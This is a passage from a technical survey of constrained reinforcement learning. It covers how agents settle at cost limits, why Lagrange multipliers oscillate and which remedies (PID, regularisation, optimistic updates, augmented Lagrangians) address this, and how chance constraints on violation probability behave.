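They recommend testing algorithms at limits on both steep and flat stretches, such as 20 and 150 for circling or 15 and 40 for reaching a goal. Results from a single limit can be misleading, because the best way to set the multiplier varied with the limit within the same task.

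### No margin for noise

An agent whose true average cost is exactly at the limit can easily exceed it in a finite test. If an evaluator runs the best feasible policy in the two-action task for 100 episodes, the measured average has a standard deviation of about 4.3, so it exceeds the limit of 25 in nearly half of such tests. A policy that takes the risky action in 29% of episodes, and so breaks the constraint, passes about a fifth of them. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that only infinitely many episodes would give the expected cost exactly.

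Results also vary between training runs. On the circling task with a limit of 25, the gradient-updated agents had an average cost of 19.94, with a standard deviation of 7.73 across the ten seeds. If the results are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of such runs would end above the limit. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its average cost is below 25. By that measure, with costs averaged over ten seeds, PPO-Lagrangian was safe on 96% of their tasks across three difficulty levels, and its PID version was safe on 79%.

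Averages over the end of training also hide variation among the many successive policies they combine. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) warns that such averages do not establish that any single policy is feasible. The *Case Study* in the documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used software library, plots the costs of individual training episodes on four tasks. PPO-Lagrangian earned some of the highest rewards on these tasks, but its costs fluctuated widely above and below the limit.

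Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. The slope of the frontier determines how much return this would sacrifice. On the goal task, their gradient-updated agents earned a return of 22.83 with a limit of 25 but only 6.62 with a limit of 10, so a margin that large would lose most of the return. On the circling task, the stricter limit did not reduce the return, which was 41.80 at 25 and 42.43 at 10. A designer who wants a margin should therefore first measure the frontier near the intended limit.

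### The limit becomes the level of harm

If agents settle near d, d is a forecast of how much harm they will do. A robot that averages 25 unsafe steps per episode will take about 25 million of them in a million episodes. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments, the gradient-updated agents mostly incurred costs close to the limit, sometimes for no extra return, so a designer who thinks of 25 as a worst case that a good agent will stay well below may underestimate the harm.

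Benchmark limits are a poor guide to how much unsafe behavior is acceptable. Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 for all 18 tasks, whether the robot was touching fragile vases or pressing the wrong button, and many later studies have kept that number. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* explains that researchers usually set limits task by task so that the constraint is neither too loose nor too tight. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it doesn't take into account how many collisions would be acceptable.

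Some researchers treat unused cost allowance as waste, and Fan and colleagues designed their algorithm to remove it. One part of each update improves reward while holding cost roughly constant, and another pushes the average cost toward the limit d from either side. If the agent is safer than required, the second part makes it less safe. On the goal-reaching task, this algorithm earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and stayed closer to the limit. Fan and colleagues measure success partly by how close the cost is to the limit.

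This makes sense if d is the right amount of harm and using all of it raises the reward. But if a reward-maximizing policy already satisfies the limit, the idealized algorithm would still drive the cost up to d without increasing the reward. Fan and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that no reward-maximizing policy satisfies the limit, which a designer often can't check before training.

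### Equal averages, different episodes

Agents with an average cost near 25 can also differ in how that cost is spread across episodes. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, tested agents on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 and reported both the overall average cost and the average for the worst half of episodes. A TRPO-Lagrangian agent on the goal task averaged 27.07 overall and 49.00 in its worst half, so its better half averaged about 5. On the hopper task, the same algorithm averaged 15.1 overall and 15.2 in its worst half, so nearly all episodes had the same cost. These figures come from ten evaluation episodes for each of three seeds, and the goal-task agent had a negative return, so they are more useful as an illustration of the difference in spread than as a measurement of it.

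Cost can also cluster within an episode. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard 25 times and one that stays inside it for 25 steps in a row have the same episode cost. A chance or CVaR constraint on C would not distinguish them either, because these constraints depend only on the total. The difference matters if harm builds up with exposure, as it does with heat or radiation.

Eckel and colleagues therefore propose a metric called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which they calculate during training:

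1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. For each batch of episodes between updates, keep the highest of these values.
3. Average the results over a stage of training, such as the final third. An optional version averages only the highest-scoring batches.

In one example, two paths past a circular danger zone have similar total costs, but the longest run of unsafe steps is eight on one path and three on the other.

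In the hardest version of Circle2D, the researchers' own test environment, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost on 11% of training steps. In the final third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so these scores correspond to about 10 and 25 consecutive unsafe steps. CPO's score used the highest value from ten episodes per batch, while WCSAC's used only one episode. Taking the highest of ten tends to raise the score, so a fairer comparison would probably widen the gap.

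An agent can have a low EMCC and still exceed the cost limit. After training in this environment, CPO had an average cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's was 0.01. TRPO-Lagrangian had an even lower EMCC than CPO, at 0.19, because it had learned a short path straight through the danger zone, but its average cost was 9. EMCC is useful alongside average cost, since an agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

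## Why the Lagrange multiplier oscillates during training

After each round of training, Lagrangian algorithms adjust the multiplier with the standard gradient update described earlier. With a step size η, the rule is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d)).

The slope of the dual function g(λ) is d − E[C], so the multiplier update is gradient descent on g. (If the limit d is zero, the multiplier can never fall; a later section covers this case.) Although g is convex, the policy can keep swinging from one extreme to the other even when the multiplier is close to its optimal value.

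### A cycle in the two-action task

In the two-action task, the best feasible policy takes the risky action in 25% of episodes, and the optimal multiplier is 0.01. Suppose that η is 0.0001, that λ starts at 0.001, and that the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. The first policy always takes the risky action and costs 100, which raises λ to 0.0085. Training then goes as follows:

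| Round | λ | Best policy at this λ | Average cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0085 | always risky | 100 | +0.0075 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | always safe | 0 | −0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0135 | always safe | 0 | −0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.0110 | always safe | 0 | −0.0025 |
| 6 | 0.0085 | always risky | 100 | +0.0075 |

Round 6 repeats round 2, so the cycle continues forever. Over one cycle, the average cost is 25 and the average reward is 1.25, the same as for the best feasible policy, but no single policy in the cycle has a cost of 25. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary round has a one-in-four chance of deploying a policy with a cost of 100 in every episode, and otherwise deploys one that never takes the risky action.

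Reducing the step size to η = 0.00001 shrinks the multiplier's swings to a tenth of their size, but the policy still switches between always taking one action and always taking the other, because a fully optimized policy mixes the two only when λ is exactly 0.01. The smaller step also prolongs the dangerous start of training, since λ takes 12 rounds to climb from 0.001 to 0.01 and the policy incurs a cost of 100 in each round.

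### Guarantees for the average and for the last policy

The policy and the multiplier act like two players in a zero-sum game, where the policy maximizes the Lagrangian and the multiplier minimizes it. If both use a method such as gradient ascent or descent, standard results guarantee that the average of their choices over training approaches a saddle point. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls this average-iterate convergence, where an iterate is the policy and multiplier after one update. The standard results do not guarantee last-iterate convergence, in which the sequence of iterates itself approaches the saddle point.

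The deployed policy is normally the last one, but an average-iterate guarantee covers only the random mixture of stored policies described earlier. Averaging the policies into one is easy in the two-action task, where the mean probability of the risky action over a cycle is 25%. It is much harder with neural networks. Moskovitz and colleagues averaged the parameters of successive networks in a task with only two states, and the averaged network did not converge, because a network's behavior is not linear in its parameters.

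Averaging results over seeds can hide the oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The averaged learning curves looked stable, but in a single run the robot alternated between walking normally, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground, which stayed under it but earned little reward.

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add that a guarantee about the limit of infinitely many updates also helps little, since the policy may oscillate and overshoot for any finite time before it converges.

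### An oscillator without friction

Real agents do not find the best policy between updates. They take a few gradient steps, so the policy changes gradually and its cost swings smoothly instead of jumping. Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the motion for neural networks in general. Let x be the parameters, f(x) the quantity to minimize (here, minus the average reward) and h(x) the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. In continuous time, the two updates are

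dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇h and dλ/dt = αh,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. (Platt and Barr scale the constraint instead of using α.) Differentiating the first equation with respect to time gives a term in dλ/dt, and substituting the second equation for it gives

d²x/dt² + A·dx/dt + αh∇h = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²h.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters back toward the limit, and the matrix A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, it resists motion in every direction. The oscillations then die out, provided the parameters and multiplier stay bounded, and the system settles at a solution that satisfies the constraint.

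The two-action task has no friction at all. With p as the probability of the risky action, f = −(1 + p) and h = 100p − 25. Both are straight lines, so their second derivatives are zero, A is zero, and the equation becomes

d²p/dt² = −10,000α(p − 0.25).

As long as p stays between 0 and 1 and λ stays positive, p oscillates around 0.25 forever without getting closer to it. The reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, which closes the duality gap but also removes the damping. Platt and Barr observed undamped oscillations in a decoding problem with a linear objective. Discrete steps make the oscillation worse. For the product xy, the simplest objective of this kind, simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward at any step size, as Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate. The reward and cost are not linear in a neural network's parameters, so a deep agent may have some damping, but this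 is not guaranteed.

In these equations, the multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, because it adds up past excess cost. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit d and peaks only when the cost has come back down to d. By then the penalty is too high, and it pushes the cost well below the limit. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag in Safety Gym and recognized it as a sign of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to the accumulated error.

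### Adding proportional and derivative control

The standard remedy in engineering is a PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues replaced the multiplier update with such a rule:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

- Δ is the current excess, E[C] − d. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost goes over the limit and cuts it as soon as the cost falls below.
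- I is the running total of Δ, which the rule never lets fall below zero. On its own, this integral term is the standard update, with K_I as the step size.
- ∂ is the increase in cost since an earlier measurement, or zero if the cost has fallen. The derivative term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

In the oscillator equation, a proportional term of strength β adds β∇h∇hᵀ to the friction matrix A, which never reduces friction in any direction. In the two-action task, it adds friction of 10,000β where there was none, so p settles at 0.25. The derivative term's effect is less certain. Stooke and colleagues show that this term responds to the curvature of the cost and warn that it may cause instability.

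Their experiments used PPO agents in Safety Gym. On DoggoButton1, where the four-legged robot must press buttons, the standard update made the cost oscillate throughout training at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits. On the same task, a derivative term removed the initial overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

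Stooke and colleagues varied the integral step K_I over several orders of magnitude on DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50. Larger steps made the oscillations faster and smaller until they disappeared. The frictionless oscillator behaves the same way. If the multiplier starts out wrong by δ, p swings by δ/√α, so quadrupling the learning rate α halves both the size and the period of the swings. But the larger steps also reduced the return. On DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues traced the lower return to the penalty, which at K_I = 0.1 jumped between its extremes from one update to the next and left the agent little chance to learn the task. With a proportional term, a moderate K_I was enough to control the oscillations. On DoggoGoal2, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed relatively high for K_I below 0.1.

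This evidence is limited because Stooke and colleagues compared step sizes on only four tasks, with four runs per setting, and their DoggoButton1 curves for different cost limits show individual runs. They chose the controller settings by hand. Each update used 13,312 steps, or about 13 episodes, so the cost estimates were noisy and the method relied on smoothing them. The right settings also depend on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, every K must also be multiplied by ten to get the same behavior. In their tests, rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient largely removed this dependence.

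Later results are mixed. In OmniSafe's case study, with five seeds on four tasks, the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian had markedly smaller extremes of cost than the standard version. Spoor and colleagues found PID less consistent than the plain update, though their PID setting may have been too slow. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) draws further on control engineering, with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The plain and PID updates are special cases of this method. It reduced oscillation in simulation but has not yet been tested on a real robot.

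### Slower multiplier steps

Many convergence proofs assume that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy is always nearly optimal for the current value of the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues point out that, in practice, this means the agent may go through many policies that break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Ding and colleagues add that methods that update the policy and the multiplier at different speeds are sensitive to their settings and hard to tune.

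### Regularized updates

Adding the entropy bonus described earlier is a more reliable way to make the last policy converge. It changes the problem slightly so that each multiplier value has a single best policy, which varies smoothly with the multiplier. In the two-action task, with a bonus weight of τ = 0.1 and the same step size and starting point as before, the successive policies have costs of about 100, 82, 2, 14, 33, 18, 31, 20 and 29, and the swings around 25 keep shrinking.

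A weaker bonus requires a smaller step. If τ is 0.05 instead, the policy reacts twice as sharply to the multiplier, and the cycling returns with the same step of 0.0001. Lu and colleagues prove that, in general, the slope of the regularized dual function can change at a rate proportional to 1/τ, so the safe step size shrinks along with τ. A weaker bonus gives a solution closer to the original optimum, but training takes longer to reach it.

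The other common change adds a penalty on the square of the multiplier, (ω/2)λ², where ω sets its strength. Montenegro and colleagues show that the best multiplier for a given policy is then the excess cost divided by ω, or zero if there is no excess. A positive multiplier therefore requires a violation. When the constraint is binding, the cost at the solution always exceeds the limit by ωλ, which is small for small ω. Ding and colleagues suggest tightening the limit slightly to compensate, and prove that the last policy can then satisfy the original constraint exactly.

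These methods have precise guarantees, but they require substantial computation and additional assumptions. The regularized method of Ding and colleagues needs on the order of 1/e⁶ updates to bring the reward and the constraint within an error e of their targets, so halving the error takes roughly 64 times as many updates. Lu and colleagues reduce the exponent to 3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. Their method takes one policy step per multiplier step, but it needs a good initial policy and a final round of policy training at the last multiplier. If the algorithm instead solves each regularized problem accurately before updating the multiplier, the exponent falls to 2.

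Several earlier proofs assumed that an episode could start in any state, which is rarely true of a robot. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption but still need at least one policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. Their theorems cover tabular policies and, with an added approximation error, policies built on fixed features. Montenegro and colleagues cover more general policies. Besides the saddle point mentioned earlier, they assume that the gradient is small only where the policy is close to optimal for the current multiplier. For a deep network, this is as hard to check as the saddle point assumption.

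### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This estimates the next gradient by assuming that the latest change will continue. On the product xy, the iterates then spiral inward to the saddle point instead of outward.

For tabular problems, Ding and colleagues prove that the error of their optimistic method eventually shrinks by a constant factor per update. The proof assumes that every state can be a starting state and that all optimal policies visit any given state with the same frequency. Lu and colleagues object that the rate depends on constants that may be unbounded, so convergence could be very slow on some problems.

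Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only one of the two players optimistic is not always enough to stop the oscillation. Proportional control can succeed while changing only the multiplier because its term can be stronger. On the product xy, with small simultaneous steps, the optimistic rule adds the latest change in one player's gradient to that gradient with a weight of exactly 1. This only cancels the outward drift, which leaves a steady cycle. A weight above 1 makes the cycle shrink. A PID controller can use any weight, which helps if the engineer finds a good one.

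Optimistic methods have done well against PID in experiments. Moskovitz and colleagues compared them on five simulated control tasks with eight seeds each, and their method, ReLOAD, finished with the highest reward after a deduction for constraint violations. They chose the tasks because standard agents oscillate on them. They also found that an earlier benchmark had used extreme limits to avoid oscillation, so good results on it are weak evidence that a method prevents oscillation. Their convergence proof covers occupancy measures but not neural networks. In a small experiment by Ding and colleagues, a PID controller hardly oscillated but ended with a reward far below the optimum, whereas the optimistic method reached the highest reward within the constraint. They used the same step size for all methods, which may not have suited PID.

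### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian also subtracts (ρ/2)(E[C] − d)² from the objective. Platt and Barr used such a term to damp oscillations that would otherwise have persisted. The term is zero when the expected cost E[C] equals the limit d, so it does not change the solution.

The quadratic penalty also breaks ties in the two-action task. At λ = 0.01, every policy has the same ordinary Lagrangian, but only the 25% mixture has no quadratic penalty. With ρ and the multiplier's step both at 0.0001 and λ starting at 0.001, the successive policies have costs of 100, 40 and 25, and the cost then stays at 25.

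*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that the augmented Lagrangian method and proportional-integral control are equivalent when the policy takes a single gradient step per multiplier update. The gradient of the quadratic term is the gradient of the average cost multiplied by ρ(E[C] − d), so the policy responds as if the multiplier were λ + ρ(E[C] − d), where the added term is the proportional term of the controller. The two methods are no longer equivalent when the agent fully optimizes its policy between updates. In that case, the augmented Lagrangian still finds the 25% mixture, while a PID controller, which only sets the multiplier, still gets either 0% or 100%.

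Work from 2026 applies the idea to deep agents, with some disagreement about its stability. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* uses the quadratic term to stabilize a network that sets a separate multiplier for each state, arguing that an immediate penalty compensates for the multiplier's delay. *CSPO* (2026) cautions that a single parameter, ρ, controls both how strongly the policy is corrected and how fast the multiplier grows. In deep reinforcement learning, where cost estimates are noisy, this can make the multiplier grow too fast and bring back the oscillation, so ρ often needs tuning for each task.

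In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add the quadratic term to agents that generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. They attribute the instability to a feedback loop in which the multiplier responds to inaccurate early cost estimates and shifts the policy toward the wrong actions. In their plots for a mobile robot after 100 training episodes, the objective is jagged without the quadratic term and smoother with it.

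They also state that the term leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the expected reward and cost are bounded and smooth. The two-action task suggests that this needs a further condition, because they penalize the expected cost of each action rather than the average cost of the policy. At λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.0001, a penalty on each action lowers the value of the risky action by 0.28 and the value of the safe action by only 0.03. The two actions would otherwise be tied, so the agent never takes the risky action, although the limit allows it in 25% of episodes.

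### Keeping the multiplier running after training

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the multiplier's oscillation instead of trying to remove it. The agent observes the multiplier as part of its state and learns before deployment how to act for each value of the multiplier. After deployment, the algorithm keeps updating the multiplier from the costs the agent incurs. The multiplier therefore tracks how far past costs have exceeded the limit, and the agent switches to a safer policy when the excess grows too large.

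In the two-action task, such an agent takes the risky action in every fourth episode, for an average cost of 25 and the optimal average reward of 1.25. In general, the method guarantees with probability one that the long-run average cost satisfies the constraint and that the average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B bounds the gap between the cost and the limit on any step. The proof assumes that some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit and that measurements of average cost are unbiased. The agent must also measure its costs while in use, so the method cannot handle harms that nobody notices until later.

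Learning the policies in advance avoids another source of overshoot. In an example where an agent must divide its time between three regions, an ordinary Lagrangian method took about 8,000 updates to change its policy after the multiplier reached a value at which a different policy was better. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

### The same multiplier, larger violations

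All these remedies are meant to produce a policy, or a sequence of policies, whose average cost is at most d. Without them, there is a one-in-four chance in the two-action task of deploying a policy that costs 100 in every episode. When they work, the deployed policy still incurs the full cost of 100 in one episode out of four.

The multiplier's updates depend only on the average cost, so they are the same for moderate and extreme violations with the same average. Suppose the risky action costs 10,000 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Its average cost is still 100, so with exact averages, every update in this section gives the same multipliers and policies as before. The policy that takes the risky action in 25% of episodes is still feasible, even though 1 episode in 400 now costs 10,000.

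## Limits on the probability of a violation

A chance constraint limits how often an episode may go over the cost limit:

P(C > d) ≤ ε.

Engineers often state safety requirements as limits on the probability of failure. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Before each rover entered the atmosphere, ground operators checked whether its probability of landing safely was above a threshold, and used the result to decide whether to correct its course. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, so ε was 9% and 4% respectively.

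In the two-action task with d = 25, every risky episode costs 100 and is a violation. A chance constraint with ε = 5% therefore allows the risky action in 5% of episodes, for an average reward of 1.05 and an average cost of 5. The expected-cost constraint allowed it in 25%.

The chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ ε allows the same policies as the value-at-risk constraint VaR(C) ≤ d, where VaR(C) is the smallest level that C exceeds with probability at most ε. If a policy meets the chance constraint, d is one of the levels that C exceeds with probability at most ε, so VaR(C) ≤ d. Conversely, if VaR(C) ≤ d, then C is no more likely to exceed d than to exceed VaR(C), which happens with probability at most ε.

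Some versions count an episode whose cost exactly equals the limit as a violation. Chow and colleagues, for example, constrain P(C ≥ d). The choice matters when costs come in whole units. In the invented cost table near the start, 5% of episodes cost more than 20, but 15% cost at least 20.

### Three events to limit

The unwanted event can be defined in three ways:

- **Total cost:** the episode cost C exceeds d.
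- **Any unsafe step:** the agent is in an unsafe state at some point in the episode. Control engineers call a limit on this probability a joint chance constraint.
- **Each step separately:** the agent is in an unsafe state at step t, with a separate limit on the probability for every t.

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0, limiting the probability of any unsafe step is the same as limiting the probability that total cost exceeds d = 0. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk this way, as the probability of ever entering an error state. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, also constrain the probability that the agent stays in a safe set for the whole episode, which they note is stricter than limiting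 the probability of a violation at each step separately.

Limiting the probability of a violation at each step can still allow a much higher probability of at least one violation during an episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent is unsafe with probability 1% at each. If the failures are independent, about 63% of episodes contain at least one. If they all fall in the same episodes, only 1% of episodes contain any, and if no two fall in the same episode, every episode contains one. A separate limit for each step suits a harm that reaches a different person at every step, since each person then faces a 1% risk. It describes the risk to the robot itself poorly, because the robot is exposed at every step.

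### Turning a probability into an average

The probability of an event is the expected value of its indicator, so P(C > d) = E[1 if C > d, otherwise 0]. Geibel and Wysotzki apply this to error states. Entering an error state incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step has a cost of 0. The total cost of an episode is therefore 0 or 1, and its expected value is the probability of failure. They warn that discounting this cost understates the risk. Chow and colleagues leave their chance constraint undiscounted because in many engineering tasks a future threat matters as much as a present one.

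Limiting the probability that total cost exceeds d needs the state augmentation described earlier, because the total depends on how costs combine within an episode. Suppose d is 25 and each of two stages costs 20 in half of all episodes and nothing in the rest. Half of the episodes are violations if the two costs fall in the same episodes, and none are if they fall in different ones. Kim and Jang prove that the tail probability of a cumulative cost, unlike its average, does not in general decompose across stages.

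With the cost so far, z, in the state, the probability follows a step-by-step recursion. Let v_h(s, z) be the probability that the episode ends above d, given that the agent is in state s at step h. After the last step, v is 1 if z > d and 0 otherwise. At earlier steps,

v_h(s, z) = Σ π_h(a | s, z)·P(s′ | s, a)·v_{h+1}(s′, z + c(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. This is an ordinary Bellman equation on a larger set of states. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same augmentation to obtain dynamic programming equations for a wider class of risk measures.

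The chance constraint is now an expected-cost constraint with a limit of ε, so the earlier results on occupancy measures, linear programs and multipliers apply to the augmented problem. Kim and Jang report that Haskell and Jain (2015) solved a problem of this kind as a linear program over occupancy measures, minimizing an expected cumulative cost under a chance constraint on that same cost. The multiplier λ becomes a one-time penalty for crossing d. In the two-action task, the optimal penalty is 1, which equals the extra reward from the risky action.

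This reformulation makes the learning signal sparse. An expected-cost constraint gives the agent feedback at every unsafe step, but the indicator gives the same feedback for an episode with a cost of 24 as for one with a cost of 0. The penalty also arrives at a single step, even if dozens of earlier steps contributed to the violation. If 1% of episodes are violations, a batch of 13 episodes, about the size Stooke and colleagues used in Safety Gym, has an 88% chance of containing none, in which case the agent learns nothing from it about which actions to avoid.

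### An experiment with a chemical tank

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximizes ξ times the expected reward, minus the risk. It starts at ξ = 0, so the agent first learns the safest policy it can, which also shows whether the limit is achievable. The algorithm then raises ξ step by step until the risk exceeds the limit. In a Lagrangian method that starts with a small multiplier, the risk starts above the limit and falls toward it.

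They tested it on a simulated tank that feeds a distillation column. At each of 16 time steps, the controller chooses one of 21 outflow rates and loses reward based on the squared distance from an ideal rate of 0.8. The inflow is random, and the tank level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 throughout. If the outflow is always 0.8, the average level reaches 0.74 after four steps, so ordinary variation in the inflow often pushes the level above 0.75.

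The baseline is a method by Li and colleagues (2002), which computes a fixed schedule of outflows and assumes that the inflow has a known Gaussian distribution. The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal rate. For the two learned controllers, this is an average over ten training runs, each tested 1,000 times.

| Controller | 20% violations allowed | 10% violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
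| Li and colleagues, fixed schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, observes the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

Observing the level gave a clear advantage. Of the two fixed schedules, the learned one was better when the allowed probability of a violation was 20% and worse when it was 10%. Lowering the limit from 20% to 10% multiplied the best controller's deviation by 2.6.

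Geibel and Wysotzki also tried an algorithm that guards against poor or variable rewards. It chose a constant outflow of 0.8 at every risk setting, because that policy earns the best possible reward without variation, even if the tank often overflows. In a harder version of the task, which also limited the concentrations of two substances, the lowest risk they reached was 6.2%, so they had no policy that would have met a 5% limit.

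### Splitting the allowed risk over time

When an episode can continue after an unsafe step, there is a simple way to limit the probability of any unsafe step without augmenting the state. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, states that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. It is therefore enough to require

P(unsafe at step 1) + … + P(unsafe at step N) ≤ ε.

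The left-hand side is the expected number of unsafe steps, so this is an expected-cost constraint with an indicator cost. A designer can give each step an equal share of the risk, ε/N, or limit only the sum and let the optimization assign more risk to the steps where it improves the objective most. According to Tech Briefs, Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata use the term "risk allocation" for distributing risk over separate constraints.

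The bound is conservative because it counts an episode with several unsafe steps several times. Suppose each of ten steps has a 1% risk of being unsafe, so the bound equals the limit of ε = 10%. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.56%, which is less than half a percentage point below the limit. If each visit to the unsafe states instead lasts five steps, only 2% of episodes contain an unsafe step, and four-fifths of the permitted risk goes unused.

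Ono and colleagues measured how much of the allowed risk went unused on a path-planning task with obstacles, random disturbances and 50 time steps. With 10% risk allowed, their policy had an expected 0.087 unsafe steps per episode, and 8.05% of 10,000 simulated episodes failed. The union bound uses the expected number of unsafe steps as an upper limit on the probability of failure, so it accounts for 0.65 of the 1.95 percentage points left unused. The rest came from the problem's non-convexity and the tolerance of the search for a multiplier. With 1% risk allowed, 0.81% of episodes failed.

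They then planned landings on real Martian terrain, a square two kilometers wide divided into four million cells. The lander could correct its course three times, with a random error each time, and had to avoid rocks and steep slopes. They aimed to minimize the distance the rover would then have to drive to reach a set number of science targets.

| Allowed risk | Risk of the chosen policy | Expected drive | Multiplier λ |
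|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 725.2 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m | 801.0 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 910.5 m |

In the middle row, the risk is far below the limit because the best landing site jumps from one science target to another as λ rises, and no value of λ gives a risk of exactly 0.1%. At the 1% limit, the multiplier makes a failed landing equivalent to 725 meters of driving. A mission planner who saw that figure would probably tighten the limit, since reducing the risk from 0.99% to 0.016% adds only seven meters to the drive.

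Paternain and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, where the transition probabilities are unknown. To keep the probability of ever being unsafe in a 100-step episode to at most 5%, they limit the average probability per step to 0.05%. They can guarantee that a suitable policy exists only if some policy becomes unsafe in at most 0.05% of episodes, because an episode that becomes unsafe might be unsafe at all 100 steps. For tasks that never end, their guarantee covers only a chosen horizon T and requires the discounted expected number of unsafe steps to be at most εγᵀ. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, extending the horizon by 100 steps reduces this limit by almost two-thirds.

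Later work tries to avoid this loss. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) gives a dynamic programming scheme that characterizes the optimal solutions for a whole mission. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that updates the policy and the multiplier using the joint probability itself, and proves that the dual value approaches a small neighborhood of its optimum if the algorithm solves each policy problem accurately.

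### Nothing left to lose

A chance constraint does not depend on how large a violation is. If the risky action in the two-action task cost 26 or 10,000 instead of 100, the best feasible policy would still take it in 5% of episodes.

If costs cannot be negative, then once the cost so far exceeds d, the probability v_h(s, z) is 1 whatever the agent does next. Later actions cannot change the penalty, so the agent maximizes reward as if there were no cost. A robot that crosses its limit at step 200 of 1,000 can drive through hazard zones for the other 800 steps. Geibel and Wysotzki rely on this in the tank task, where they end the episode at the first violation and deduct nothing for the remaining steps. They argue that the controller could then use the ideal outflow, and that further violations "do not make things worse" for the constraint.

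The constraint can even make it optimal for the agent to concentrate damage in a few episodes. Suppose an episode offers ten separate opportunities to gain 1 unit of reward at a cost of 26, with d = 25 and ε = 5%. The best feasible policy takes all ten in 5% of episodes and none in the rest. Those 5% of episodes cost 260 each, and the average gain over all episodes is 0.5. Taking only one opportunity in each of them would exceed d just as often but gain a tenth as much.

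The union bound removes this incentive because it counts every unsafe step. Limiting the expected number of risky choices to 0.05 reduces the average gain to 0.05, however the agent distributes them. Counting every unsafe step, which looked wasteful in the previous calculations, gives an agent that has already failed once a reason to return to safety.

What happens at d determines whether indifference after a violation is a defect. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that explodes above some temperature or pressure. They argue that when lives are at stake, it seems inappropriate to count the explosion as a negative reward and combine it with the plant's yield. After an explosion, the controller has no further damage to limit, so the probability of an explosion is the right thing to control. The same is true of a lander crash. Chow and colleagues likewise consider VaR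 particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision, but note that it does not measure the size of costs above the VaR threshold.

Few limits on a total mark a point where the harm changes abruptly. A Safety Gym robot's 26th unsafe step is no different from its 25th, and a further dose can still harm a patient who is already over the limit. Kim and Jang defend the chance constraint for budgets by arguing that an operator can state the probability of an overrun in advance and be held to it. That is a good reason to report the probability, but the consequences for the operator still depend on the size of the overrun. When harm keeps growing past d, a chance constraint needs a second limit that depends on how large the violations are.

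### Which cases the probability covers

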